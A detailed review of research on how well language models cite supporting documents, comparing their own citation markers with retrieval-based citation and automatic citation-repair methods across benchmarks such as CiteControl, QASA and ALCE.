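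NeoQA also doesn't label which of the two articles comes last in the chain, so Buchmann and Gurevych assigned hop 0 to the one that shared more words with the answer. This method makes hop 0 the more explicit document by definition and will sometimes put the articles in the wrong order. A cleaner experiment would take the same two-hop questions, reword the answer in the hop 0 article, and check whether models then cite the other article more often.

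### Too few citations

Average recall understates the problem for readers, who need all the evidence to check an answer. A model that cites only one of two needed documents in half its answers, and both in the rest, still has an average recall of 75. Buchmann and Gurevych report failure counts from which one can calculate how often a correct answer came with incomplete evidence.

| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers with evidence missing | NeoQA: correct answers with evidence missing |
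|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 12% |

On MuSiQue, models miss evidence mostly because they stop citing too soon. In the 504 cases where GPT-5.2 answered correctly but left evidence out, it wrote on average one citation fewer than the question needed, and 89% of the citations it wrote were correct. Hardly any model omitted citations altogether. On NeoQA, wrong citations account for more of the missing evidence. When Qwen3-32B missed evidence there, it was short by only 0.4 citations on average, but a third of its citations pointed to the wrong article.

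Models that omit fewer citations seem to get more of them wrong. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had nearly the same recall on MuSiQue (75.4 and 74.2). In its failures, Phi-4 wrote on average 0.5 citations too few, and 73% of the citations it did write were right. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 1.3 too few, and 92% were right. Recall therefore depends partly on how readily a model adds another citation, which might change with the prompt.

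For most models, the first citation was right more often than the last, which suggests that they list documents roughly in order of confidence and supports treating the order as a ranking. The GPT models were the exception, as their precision stayed high from the first citation to the last. They may be stopping while they could still cite correctly, in which case asking them for more citations would lower precision only slightly.

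### What the models already knew

Buchmann and Gurevych expected a model to cite documents less well when it could answer the question from its training, because it would need the documents less. To test this, they asked each model the RepliQA and MuSiQue questions without any documents. They counted a question as answerable from training if the model's F1 was above 0.7 and as unanswerable if it was below 0.3, and dropped the questions in between. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so for those they compared the original BoolQ with BoolQ-M, which uses invented names. The invented names made it harder to answer from training. Without documents, GPT-5.2 answered 83.3% of BoolQ correctly but only 45.2% of BoolQ-M.

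Prior knowledge improved citation for some models and worsened it for others on RepliQA and the yes/no questions. On MuSiQue it clearly helped, contrary to what Buchmann and Gurevych expected. But this doesn't show that memorizing an answer improves citation, because the questions a model can answer from memory are probably about better-known subjects and involve easier reasoning chains, and their documents may also be easier to recognize. Replacing the names in the same questions, as they did with BoolQ, would remove most of that difference.

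GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 36.0 on MuSiQue without documents, compared with 75.8 with them. In some of the cases where it left out an early document, it may have relied on memory and not needed that document.

NeoQA's events are invented, so models can't answer from memory, but they can still answer some questions without the evidence. GPT-5.2 chose the right option 46.7% of the time without seeing any articles, compared with 16.7% for blind guessing, so the questions and options must contain clues. Lucky guesses also pass the filter. Llama-3.1-8B got 55.4% of NeoQA right, and if it guessed evenly among the six options whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about one in six of its correct answers was luck. Failing to cite evidence for a lucky guess is hardly a citation failure. Llama-3.2-1B answered 19.1% correctly, barely better than chance, so its filtered recall of 8.6 is little evidence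 of how it cites.

### How fair the comparison with retrieval is

Searching with the correct answer gives the retriever little advantage on filtered recall, because that measure covers only correct answers, and the model's own answer would then give the search nearly the same words. The advantage does matter when predicting how a retriever performs across all answers, including wrong ones.

The more obvious problem is that the retrievers' scores cover every question, while each model's scores cover only the questions it answered correctly, which are probably easier. For six of the models, Buchmann and Gurevych also scored the retrievers on just the questions that model answered correctly. The table shows three of the six.

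| Model whose correct answers count | MuSiQue: model's markers | MuSiQue: BM25 | MuSiQue: Dragon | NeoQA: model's markers | NeoQA: BM25 | NeoQA: Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.9 | 50.6 | 74.4 | 53.0 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 49.6 | 71.8 | 61.6 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 50.5 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 68.7 |

The unequal question sets matter little, since BM25 and Dragon gain at most about 5 points over their scores on all questions. Each row now compares the methods on the same questions, and which method does better depends on the model. Dragon recovers much more evidence than the two smaller models. It recovers slightly less than Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue and much less on NeoQA. GPT-5.2 wasn't one of the six, but it led Dragon by nearly 17 points on MuSiQue, so a correction of this size would not erase its lead.

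Recall also favors retrievers because it doesn't count wrong citations. By design, a retriever returns at least one document too many on every question. On BoolQ-M, Dragon has perfect recall but a precision of only 50%, because one of its two citations is always wrong. On MuSiQue, it has a recall of 70.4 and returns one more document than the question needs, so roughly half of its citations must be wrong too. Qwen3-32B has about the same recall there, but 89% of its citations were right even when it failed, so a reader would have far fewer useless documents to open.

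The benchmark also removes the need to choose how many documents a retriever cites. In practice, someone has to set that number in advance, without knowing how many documents each question needs. A retriever that always cited two would find at most half the evidence for a four-hop question, while one that always cited five would cite at least three wrong documents for a two-hop question.

### Other tests and newer models

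No other team appears to have rerun CiteControl. The closest independent test is by Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They used 50 questions from a news dataset, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. They gave three models all the needed articles plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters, and asked for an answer and the numbers of the lines it was based on. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. But they answered correctly and cited every needed line on only 28%, 8% and 28% of the questions, respectively.

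About a third of the correct answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had complete evidence, as did a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The figure for GPT-5.2 on MuSiQue was 70%. Finding every labelled line in a text the length of a short book is much harder than picking paragraphs from a list of 20, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 is twice as good as GPT-5. And with 50 questions, each one changes the result by two percentage points. In both studies, a correct answer was a poor sign of complete citations.

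Banerjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the Kinshasa case. They hid two sentences in a long text, one saying that a character was vegan and the other that brandade is a fish dish, and asked who could not eat brandade. The second sentence states something that a model may already know. Averaged over such questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%. An older OpenAI model, o3-mini, cited the first 54.9% of the time and the second 88.4%. The tendency to leave out background facts evidently depends on the model, and some models now show little of it, at least when the text contains a single pair of relevant sentences. The experiment doesn't compare explicit with implicit evidence, because both sentences in the templates for this setting mention a character by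 name.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) covers the newest models with comparable results. Imran and Solanky asked eight models 100 questions about scientific papers, one paper at a time, and measured what share of the sections needed for the answer each model quoted. Quoting any of several suitable passages counted as covering a section. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 96% of the needed sections, GPT-5.4 90% and Claude Opus 4.7 88%. GPT-OSS-120B, which CiteControl also includes, came last with 64%. On the multi-hop questions, coverage ranged from 54% to 96%, and most models had lower coverage than on simple lookups.

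Some of these newer models make the opposite mistake to the one in CiteControl. Only 57% of Claude Opus 4.7's citations matched a needed passage, which Imran and Solanky attribute to over-citing. The prompt may be the cause, since the application they used makes models attach a quotation to every claim, while CiteControl asks for a short answer followed by a few numbers. The results are also less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and the expected evidence, which could favour that model, and only about 24 of the 100 questions seem to have been multi-hop. Since the application searched the paper before the model answered, a section could also be missing because the search failed to find it.

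Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on datasets with known sources. The models often left out citations when the answer was yes or no, which is a reason to be careful with CiteControl's result on yes/no questions. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8 on BoolQ-M, so it can evidently cite for such answers when the examples in the prompt show it how. In the same paper, 81.8% of the citations on a set of biomedical questions pointed to the first two of five documents. CiteControl used one fixed set of documents for each question, and Buchmann and Gurevych leave it to later work to study the effects of how those documents are chosen and combined.

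The labels can be wrong about what evidence an answer needs. *REALHOP* (2026) deletes the evidence labeled as necessary from multi-hop questions and checks whether models still find the answer. Sometimes they do, because they have memorized it, find a shorter route that the labels omit, or use a surface clue. A model that cites a shorter route in the documents gives good evidence but scores lower on recall. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a related problem in long visual documents, where the same fact appears in several places and the labels list only one. When many of the 91 tested systems cited the same unlabeled passage, it was often valid evidence. CiteControl guards against such duplicates in RepliQA and NeoQA by choosing distractors that lack the relevant information. Buchmann and Gurevych kept MuSiQue's original labels and distractors, so some of the failures on that dataset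 could be due to mistakes in the data.

CiteControl's answers average between one and about six words, and the needed documents are always in the prompt. A longer answer spreads its claims over many sentences that each need their own sources, but it also gives a search more words to match. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Imran and Solanky compared the models' own citations with those a retriever finds by searching on the finished answers. GPT-5.2 is still the newest model with results from a direct comparison on known evidence.

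## Tests of citation repair on human-labelled passages

A system can sometimes repair a citation to the wrong passage by pointing it to a better one. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues tested which method finds a better passage most often. They used research papers in which people had already marked the evidence for each answer. The answers are longer than CiteControl's.

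### Finding the supporting passage

The questions come from *QASA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a dataset about AI and machine learning papers. People who regularly read such papers wrote the questions. For each question, an expert saw the ten paragraphs that an embedding model rated most relevant, marked those containing evidence, noted what each one contributed, and wrote an answer from the notes. If none of the ten helped, the expert could choose other paragraphs.

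Goo and colleagues gave six methods the same query for each of 1,375 questions and counted how often each method ranked a marked passage first, in the top three, or in the top five. A passage picked at random would be a marked one about 3% of the time. The support judge in the table, a small model called AttrScore-3B, ranks passages by the probability of support it assigns to each.

| Method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 |
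|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Support judge's score | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The Gemma models beat BM25 but the Qwen models did worse than it, so whether a language model is worth using here depends on the model. BM25 catches up with Gemma as more candidates are counted, and a tool that showed readers five candidates would gain nothing from using Gemma on this dataset. Qwen's scores hardly rise when candidates after the first are counted, presumably because the Qwen models listed only one or two passages.

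The paper calls the Gemma and Qwen results "self-attribution", but every method got the same query, so the models can't have been adding citations to answers they had written. They chose a source for a finished answer, which is post-hoc citation by a second model call. The results don't measure how well Gemma would place citation markers while writing.

The labels probably help BM25, because the experts composed their answers from notes on the marked paragraphs and probably reused some of the wording. A language model may paraphrase more. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) used BM25 to compare 71 Chinese sentences written by a model with their sources, and 67 scored below published cut-offs for copied text. BM25 could still cite these sentences correctly, because the right source only has to score higher than the others. Goo and colleagues also left out dense retrievers, although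 one of them, Dragon, did much better than BM25 on CiteControl's yes/no questions.

### Word overlap and the room for combining methods

Goo and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much wording the answer shares with the marked passage. They measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. The table gives recall at 1.

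| Questions | Number | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with more overlap | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Half with less overlap | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Quarter with the least overlap | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 |

(The paper's main text gives BM25's score in the lowest quarter as 0.31 instead of 0.299.) Gemma's implied lead in the second-lowest quarter was only about 5 points, 0.74 to 0.69, so roughly four fifths of its net lead comes from the lowest quarter.

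This fits CiteControl, where BM25 did worst when shared words identified few of the needed documents. But low Jaccard overlap doesn't always mean the evidence is implicit. An answer of five words scores at most 0.05 against a passage with 100 different words, even if the passage contains all five. The lowest quarter probably includes many short answers, which give any method little information to use. That may partly explain why Gemma's recall drops too.

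The two methods also miss different passages. Only Gemma-4-26B was right on 177 questions, and only BM25 was right on 80. Goo and colleagues don't report the recall of a perfect chooser between the two, but it can be estimated from their counts. Gemma's recall of 0.761 corresponds to about 1,046 of the 1,375 questions. Adding the 80 that only BM25 got right gives 1,126, or a recall of 0.82. Both methods were wrong on the remaining 249.

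A perfect chooser, which picks the right method whenever either one is right, would score 0.82. That is 6 points better than Gemma and 13 better than BM25, but a real chooser would gain less because it has to predict which method is right. In the 257 cases where exactly one method was right, Gemma was right 69% of the time, so a chooser should choose BM25 over Gemma only when it has a specific reason to. Adding the two methods' scores could in principle do better than 0.82, since a passage that both methods rank second might come out first. Goo and colleagues didn't try this.

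He et al. found a bigger advantage for a language model on a harder task. They took sentences in which one published paper cites another, and experts selected the sentences in the cited paper that bear on the claim, about seven on average. A BM25 search followed by a cross-encoder returned 25 sentences, which included 37.9% of those the experts selected. GPT-5-mini returned at most ten, which included 50.1%. Using He et al.'s rewritten claims as queries raised these figures to 45.4% for the search and 64.4% for GPT-5-mini.

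BM25's word matching probably did not cause the lower figures. BM25 passed its top 1,000 sentences to the cross-encoder, and few papers have that many sentences, so the cross-encoder must have done nearly all of the ranking.

Finding more evidence also didn't always improve the verdicts. Nine small classifiers that judged whether each citation was accurate scored between 0.43 and 0.44 (macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) with the first three sets of evidence. With the fourth set they scored 0.55, the same as with the evidence experts selected.

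### Supporting and contradicting passages

Shared words show that a passage is on the same topic as the answer, but not that it supports the answer. For example, if the answer is "A coup took place on 28 March 2004" and a document contains the sentence "No coup took place on 28 March 2004", BM25 would rank the document near the top because it contains nearly every word of the answer and BM25 does not penalise the added "No".

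Goo and colleagues tested Jaccard overlap and the support judge on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages that people labelled as supporting or refuting them. Average Jaccard overlap was almost the same for supporting passages (0.064) and refuting ones (0.055). The support judge gave supporting passages an average probability of 0.83 and refuting ones 0.50. An average of 0.50 means that the judge rated many refuting passages as likely support, so the separation is not as clean as Goo and colleagues claim.

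### Replacing citations without checking them first

The simplest repair always uses citations chosen by a search instead of the model's own. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, tried this on a question-answering product they were developing at Amazon. Their program cuts the answer into "factual points", each ending at a citation. If the model gave a point two citations, the program scores all the retrieved documents against that point and cites the top two instead.

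They compared several ways of matching a point to a document. The keyword score counts the words that the two share. Weighting rare words more heavily, as BM25 does, worked badly on their specialized documents, where "yield" means one thing in farming and another in finance. A second version multiplies the keyword score by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the document's search score for the user's question. BERTScore compares vectors instead of spellings. It finds the closest match in the document for each word of the point and averages the similarities. They also trained a version of BERTScore on examples from their own documents. The last method asks a language model for the number of the best document.

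Two auditors who knew the subject checked the answers to 50 questions for each method. An answer counted as accurate only if it scored at least 0.8 on each of five measures of relevance, correctness and completeness, and contained at most one invented fact. The table shows gains over the uncorrected answers of an unnamed "Model C".

| Scoring method | Accurate answers | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per point (90th percentile) |
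|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | +12.7% | +12% | 0.014 |
| Keywords and search score | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| BERTScore | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| BERTScore, trained | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| Language model | +1.9% | +7% | 1.586 |

Maheshwari and colleagues don't report Model C's accuracy. Most of their percentages are close to multiples of 2.6, as they would be if Model C had answered 38 of the 50 questions accurately. If so, the best methods fixed about six answers, and the gap between 15.5% and 15.8% isn't meaningful. Still, counting words did about as well as a trained neural network and took a fraction of the time.

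The keyword method with the search score also helped two of the other three models, but it hurt Model B, which already cited well. Model B was 21% more accurate than Model C without correction, but only 10.5% more accurate with it. The program replaces correct citations as readily as wrong ones, so it lowers the accuracy of a model that cites better than the search does.

CiteFix also keeps the number of citations the model wrote. If a model answers the coup question and cites only document 4, CiteFix can replace that document with another but can't add document 2 as a second citation. Too few citations caused most of the missing evidence on MuSiQue, which this kind of repair would not fix.

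Qian, Wang and colleagues tested CiteFix independently in *AtomCite* (2026). They rebuilt it from its description and ran it on scanned business and legal documents, with a language model choosing the page. They had planted errors that left only 318 of 928 citations (34.3%) correct, and CiteFix raised this to 50.3%. It could have reached 61% at most, because the correct page was among its candidates for only 251 of the 610 wrong citations. For another 111, the correct page was too far from the cited one to be a candidate, and for the remaining 248, no page fully supported the claim.

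### Checking before and after a replacement

A check before the replacement protects citations that are already right, and a check afterwards can reject a bad substitute. Goo and colleagues combine the methods in this order:

1. The support judge compares each sentence with the passage it cites. If the passage supports the sentence, the citation stays.
2. If not, BM25 ranks the other passages and proposes the top one.
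3. The judge checks the proposed passage. If it supports the sentence, the system moves the citation there.
4. If it doesn't, the system leaves the sentence in place and marks it as unverified, so that a person can review it.

In one example, a model wrote that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but the passage it cited says only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25 retrieved a passage about how machine learning models leak information, the judge accepted it, and the system moved the citation to that passage. In another example, a model wrote that unsupervised fine-tuning may need further training to work best, but the cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval-augmented generation. No other passage supported the claim, so the system flagged it.

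Goo and colleagues ran four open models in OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that write cited literature reviews. They report, without giving a number, that most of the claims that deserved flagging had no support in any of the passages provided. Searching those passages again therefore cannot repair these claims.

Maheshwari and colleagues found the opposite. Another retrieved document supported about 80% of the facts that Model C's citations failed to support, and between 67% and 91% for the other three models they audited. The results may differ because the newer models that Goo and colleagues used misplace fewer citations, which would make invented claims a larger share of the remaining failures. The two teams also identified failures differently, one with a lenient judge and the other with human auditors. Developers considering automatic repair would do well to check a sample of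 failures by hand first, since repair can only be worthwhile if another retrieved document usually supports the claim.

*AtomCite* handles both kinds of failure. It checks the claim against the text and image of the cited page, then looks at the two pages on either side. If one supports the claim, it moves the citation there, and if none does, it deletes the claim. On the planted errors, this raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to 87–90%, depending on which of three frontier models did the checking, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. Deletion accounts for much of the difference from CiteFix. When the right page was within reach, *AtomCite* recovered it 68% to 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for CiteFix.

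Citations can also be checked before the final answer is written. In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted an answer with citations, and a support judge discarded the sentences that their cited sources didn't support. The model then extracted more evidence from each passage, the judge checked that too, and the model rewrote what was left as the final answer. Without the judge, citation F1 (the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall) fell from 77.7 to 68.9 for Llama-3-8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. No people graded these citations. The judge, TRUE, is also the standard grader for this measure, so the system was partly selecting sentences that would pass grading. But using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge gave nearly the same score on 200 questions (79.2 against 80.1), so the shared judge probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

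### How far to trust the judge

On a held-out part of SciFact, AttrScore-3B accepted 94% of the supported claims but also 52% of the unsupported ones. If citation errors were as hard to detect as those, about half of the bad citations would pass the first check and never reach BM25. A bad replacement would have a similar chance of passing the second check, because the same model does both checks.

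Judging one passage at a time causes a different problem for multi-hop answers. In the coup example, documents 2 and 4 together support the correct answer, but a strict judge that read each one alone would reject both, so the system would flag the answer.

Results also vary between judges. Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same output, and the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Part of that range comes from differences between the systems that wrote the answers. The 3% is for models working without a literature-review system, which had slightly lower rates under every judge. A sample of 300 citations gives a cleaner comparison, with AttrScore flagging 4%, GPT-4o 7%, and a strict judge based on the language model DeBERTa 18%.

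Many of the strict judges' flags are false alarms. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75% of the claims that people had labelled as supported, and GPT-4o rejected 54%. Across all possible cut-offs, the three judges separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so much of their disagreement comes from their different cut-offs. Cut-offs can't explain all of it, though. The published agreement rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 of the 300 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common. If the two differed only in strictness, GPT-4o's 20 would include all 13 of AttrScore's.

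*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar gap between two judges on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a commercial search tool that summarizes Reddit comments. One judge found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other found 11.0%, but both judges found only 8.7% of the same claims unsupported.

For repair, the judge also has to identify the type of error, because a misplaced citation needs a new source and an unsupported claim may need deleting. In *GANDR* (2026), a legal citation checker labelled statements as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Its labels matched those of two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. "Miscited" was its least reliable label, correct in 15 of 35 cases.

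Automatic labels can reverse a comparison between citation checkers. *AtomCite* started with 2,468 citations by language models that seemed wrong because the cited page wasn't among the labelled ones. By that measure, a checker that read only the scanned text caught more errors than one that also saw the page image. Two people reviewed the disputed cases and found that 450 of the supposed errors were correct citations. The text-only checker had wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of those, while the checker that also saw the image had flagged 5% to 12%.

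One way to use an imperfect judge is to set its cut-off with labelled examples. Goo and colleagues take n citations known to be unsupported, sort them by the judge's score from lowest to highest, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the k-th, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of bad citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new bad citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the 99 sorted scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th. *CiteGuard* applies related statistics to the claims that a system keeps. On two question-answering and fact-checking datasets, it cut the unsupported share of those claims from between 28% and 31% to below 10%, and still kept 86% to 92% of the supported ones.

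Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their cut-off using passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to recognize as irrelevant. The cut-off caught 90% of these passages but only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is on topic but contradicts the claim. With this cut-off, a person would have to review about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. To catch 90% of the contradicted claims, the system would have to flag about 46% of all citations.

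## Comparisons on longer answers graded by models and people

Longer answers are harder to grade because few datasets list the sources that each sentence of a free-form answer needs. The broadest comparison on such answers, by Saxena and colleagues in 2025, favours post-hoc citation. Two earlier studies that gave both methods the same model and documents mostly favour generation-based citation, provided the model writes citation markers well. Plain search does best when the model writes them poorly or when the answer repeats the source's wording.

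### Post-hoc citation on four datasets

Saxena and colleagues tested eight methods, four of each kind. Seven used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, or a version of it with extra training. The datasets were ALCE, LongBench-Cite (tasks on long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a reference) and FEVER (claims to check).

The table compares two pairs of methods, one simple and one advanced. In the simple pair, a dense retriever and a cross-encoder find evidence, and the model either writes an answer with citation markers or adds them to a draft. The advanced generation-based method also has the model reason step by step. The advanced post-hoc method repeatedly searches for evidence, then attaches citations and verifies them. Each cell gives correctness (the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall) followed by coverage, both in percent.

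| Dataset | Simple, generation-based | Simple, post-hoc | Advanced, generation-based | Advanced, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32, 34 | 34, 62 | 21, 37 | 42, 75 |
| LongBench-Cite | 17, 58 | 9, 78 | 12, 65 | 12, 78 |
| REASONS | 28, 80 | 27, 81 | 27, 97 | 26, 99 |
| FEVER | 77, 70 | 67, 75 | 94, 27 | 77, 74 |

(The paper's main text gives 75% for the last correctness figure instead of 77%.)

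On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc method did about twice as well on both measures. On FEVER, the generation-based method was more often correct but had much lower coverage. Based on results like these, Saxena and colleagues recommend trying post-hoc citation first in high-stakes applications and using generation-based citation only when a task needs very high precision, such as strict claim verification.

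The advanced methods differ in much more than when they cite, so comparing the two simple methods is the better test of timing. In that comparison, post-hoc citation has higher coverage on all four datasets, while generation-based citation has higher correctness on three. Both results fit the recommendation if coverage means what it seems to mean.

The paper's coverage scores are hard to interpret. It defines coverage as the share of the labelled sources that appear in the response, which is nearly the same as its definition of recall, but the two scores differ widely. The advanced generation-based method has 88% recall and only 27% coverage on FEVER, while the post-hoc method has 32% recall and 75% coverage on ALCE. One chart labels the measure "entailed coverage", so a judge may be giving credit for text that a source supports. Without a clearer definition, I would put more weight on correctness,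 where neither method has a consistent lead.

Post-hoc citation also did better with human graders. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. An output passed only if its cited sources backed every claim. 78% of post-hoc outputs passed, compared with 69% of generation-based ones. However, 37% of post-hoc outputs and 41% of generation-based ones had citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference collection. The 78% and 37% add up to 115%, so at least 15% of post-hoc outputs passed despite having such a citation.

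These averages cover different mixes of tests, because one generation-based method ran on only two datasets and one post-hoc method on only one. They also include a strange result from the simplest post-hoc method, which does no search. On ALCE it scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the advanced method's score, with perfect precision, but on LongBench-Cite it scored 4%. Its prompt asks the model to answer and then insert citations in a single response, so it is barely post-hoc. Averaged over every test, post-hoc citation leads on automatic correctness by 32% to 28%, but without the 88% result the two are level at 28%. The paper gives the human grades only as averages, so the same result may be raising those too.

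These results also don't show that BM25 would be enough on its own, because in both post-hoc methods in the table, a language model attaches the citations after a search. The extra step can also be slow. The simple post-hoc method took 10.1 seconds per example on REASONS, while its generation-based counterpart took 4.1. Of the advanced pair, the post-hoc method was faster on ALCE, taking 6 seconds while step-by-step reasoning took 17.

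### Changing only when the model cites

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of citation timing more cleanly in *LongCite*. They gave GLM-4, a large Chinese model, long documents in English and Chinese. The model either wrote citations with its answer or answered first and added them in a second call. It cited either individual sentences or 128-token chunks, chosen from either the whole document or the parts that a dense retriever had found. GPT-4o graded the citations, and the table gives citation F1 on a 100-point scale.

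| What the model could cite | Citations written with the answer | Citations added by a second call |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks from the whole document | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| Sentences from the whole document | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Chunks found by search | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| Sentences found by search | 79.1 | 62.8 |

Generation-based citation scored higher in every comparison, by 4 to 16 points. The two search rows are a less fair comparison. The generation-based version searched with the question and answered using only the passages it found, so its answers stayed close to those passages. The post-hoc version answered from the whole document and then searched with the answer.

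Citing while writing made the answers somewhat worse. When GLM-4 read the whole document and cited as it wrote, its correctness score was 95% of its score without citations. This fell to 87% when it read only retrieved chunks and 79% when it read only retrieved sentences, though much of that loss probably came from what it hadn't read. Post-hoc citation didn't lower correctness, because the second call left the text of the answers unchanged. A developer who already has good answers might reasonably accept slightly worse citations to keep those answers intact.

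Training can remove this drawback. Zhang and colleagues used a post-hoc pipeline to add citations to 44,600 answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them to cite as it writes. The trained model's citation F1 was 72.0, compared with 65.8 for the pipeline that produced its training data. Its answers were also 7% more correct than those of the same base model trained on the same questions and answers without citations. *C²-Cite* also trains a model to write citation markers, with the aim of tying each marker more closely to the content of its source.

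### Search without a second model call

The early evidence against retrieval-based citation comes from ALCE, where Gao and colleagues tested a method called PostCite in 2023. PostCite used a dense retriever to pick the best of 100 passages for each sentence of a finished answer. On ASQA, citation recall was 26.7 for PostCite and 73.6 for ChatGPT citing passages in its prompt. On ELI5, which has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the scores were 15.5 and 51.1.

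The model behind the PostCite answers was given no documents. Gao and colleagues read its outputs and found many that were correct but resembled none of the passages, so the search had little to match. On ELI5, its answers still covered 18.6% of the expected claims, while ChatGPT with passages in its prompt covered 12.0%, apparently because irrelevant passages distracted it.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of ChatGPT's advantage over PostCite came from reading passages before answering. When PostCite searched with answers from a small model that had read five passages, its recall on ASQA rose from 26.7 to 58.1, which closes two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of reading, because the small model had trained on ASQA and gave less complete answers. PostCite also added just one citation per sentence, so it couldn't support a sentence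 that needed two passages. ALCE's low scores for search are therefore weak evidence about systems in which the model reads the documents first.

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), two of whom later built CiteControl, tested such systems on six tasks with long documents in *Attribute or Abstain*. Their post-hoc method is retrieval-based citation in the strict sense and uses the question and answer as the query. For each task, they used whichever of five retrievers, including BM25, worked best with GPT-3.5's answers. The table gives average evidence quality on a 100-point scale.

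| Model | Its own markers | Search after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on each task | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| Longchat-7B | 10.5 | 40.5 |

The search scores vary much less than the marker scores, so the better method depends mostly on how well the model writes markers. Size wasn't decisive, since training put Flan-T5-XL ahead of GPT-4 even though it has only about 3 billion parameters. Mistral and Longchat, which had only instructions and three examples, often failed to produce usable citations. Neither method changed answer quality much for the top three models, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a loss.

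Buchmann and colleagues also tried three approaches that search before the model answers. In one, the model answered from only the few passages that a search had picked as evidence. For the top three models, this gave lower evidence quality than both methods in the table. The other two first cut the document to ten passages. This raised the marker scores of GPT-3.5 (from 52.3 to 56.2) and the two weak models, but lowered GPT-4's to 57.0.

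Their advice to use search with small prompted models is now partly out of date. A year later, Llama-3.1-8B cited almost perfectly on CiteControl's single-source questions, though it still did worse than dense retrieval on the multi-hop ones.

The newest of these comparisons, by Yeginbergen and colleagues in June 2026, shows that small models can still struggle when the format is demanding. Their system, FullCite, requires a document identifier and an exact quotation after every claim. It comes in three versions:

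- The prompted version relies on the model to follow instructions.
- The repaired version takes a quotation that isn't exact and replaces it with the most similar text from the cited document.
- The constrained version allows only tokens that fit the citation format and, inside a quotation, only text from the document.

The table compares FullCite with a search that uses BM25 and sentence vectors to match finished answers to sources. Gemma-3-12B wrote those answers, so the FullCite results are the ones for Gemma. Each cell gives F1 for finding the right documents, followed by F1 for finding the right passage within them.

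| Method | ASQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search after the answer | 93.7, 75.1 | 47.4, 16.8 | 82.5, 32.7 |
| FullCite, prompted | 18.2, 12.4 | 36.6, 28.8 | 42.2, 16.0 |
| FullCite, repaired | 53.2, 41.8 | 43.4, 20.9 | 44.2, 30.1 |
| FullCite, constrained | 39.4, 30.0 | 38.9, 20.8 | 56.1, 27.3 |

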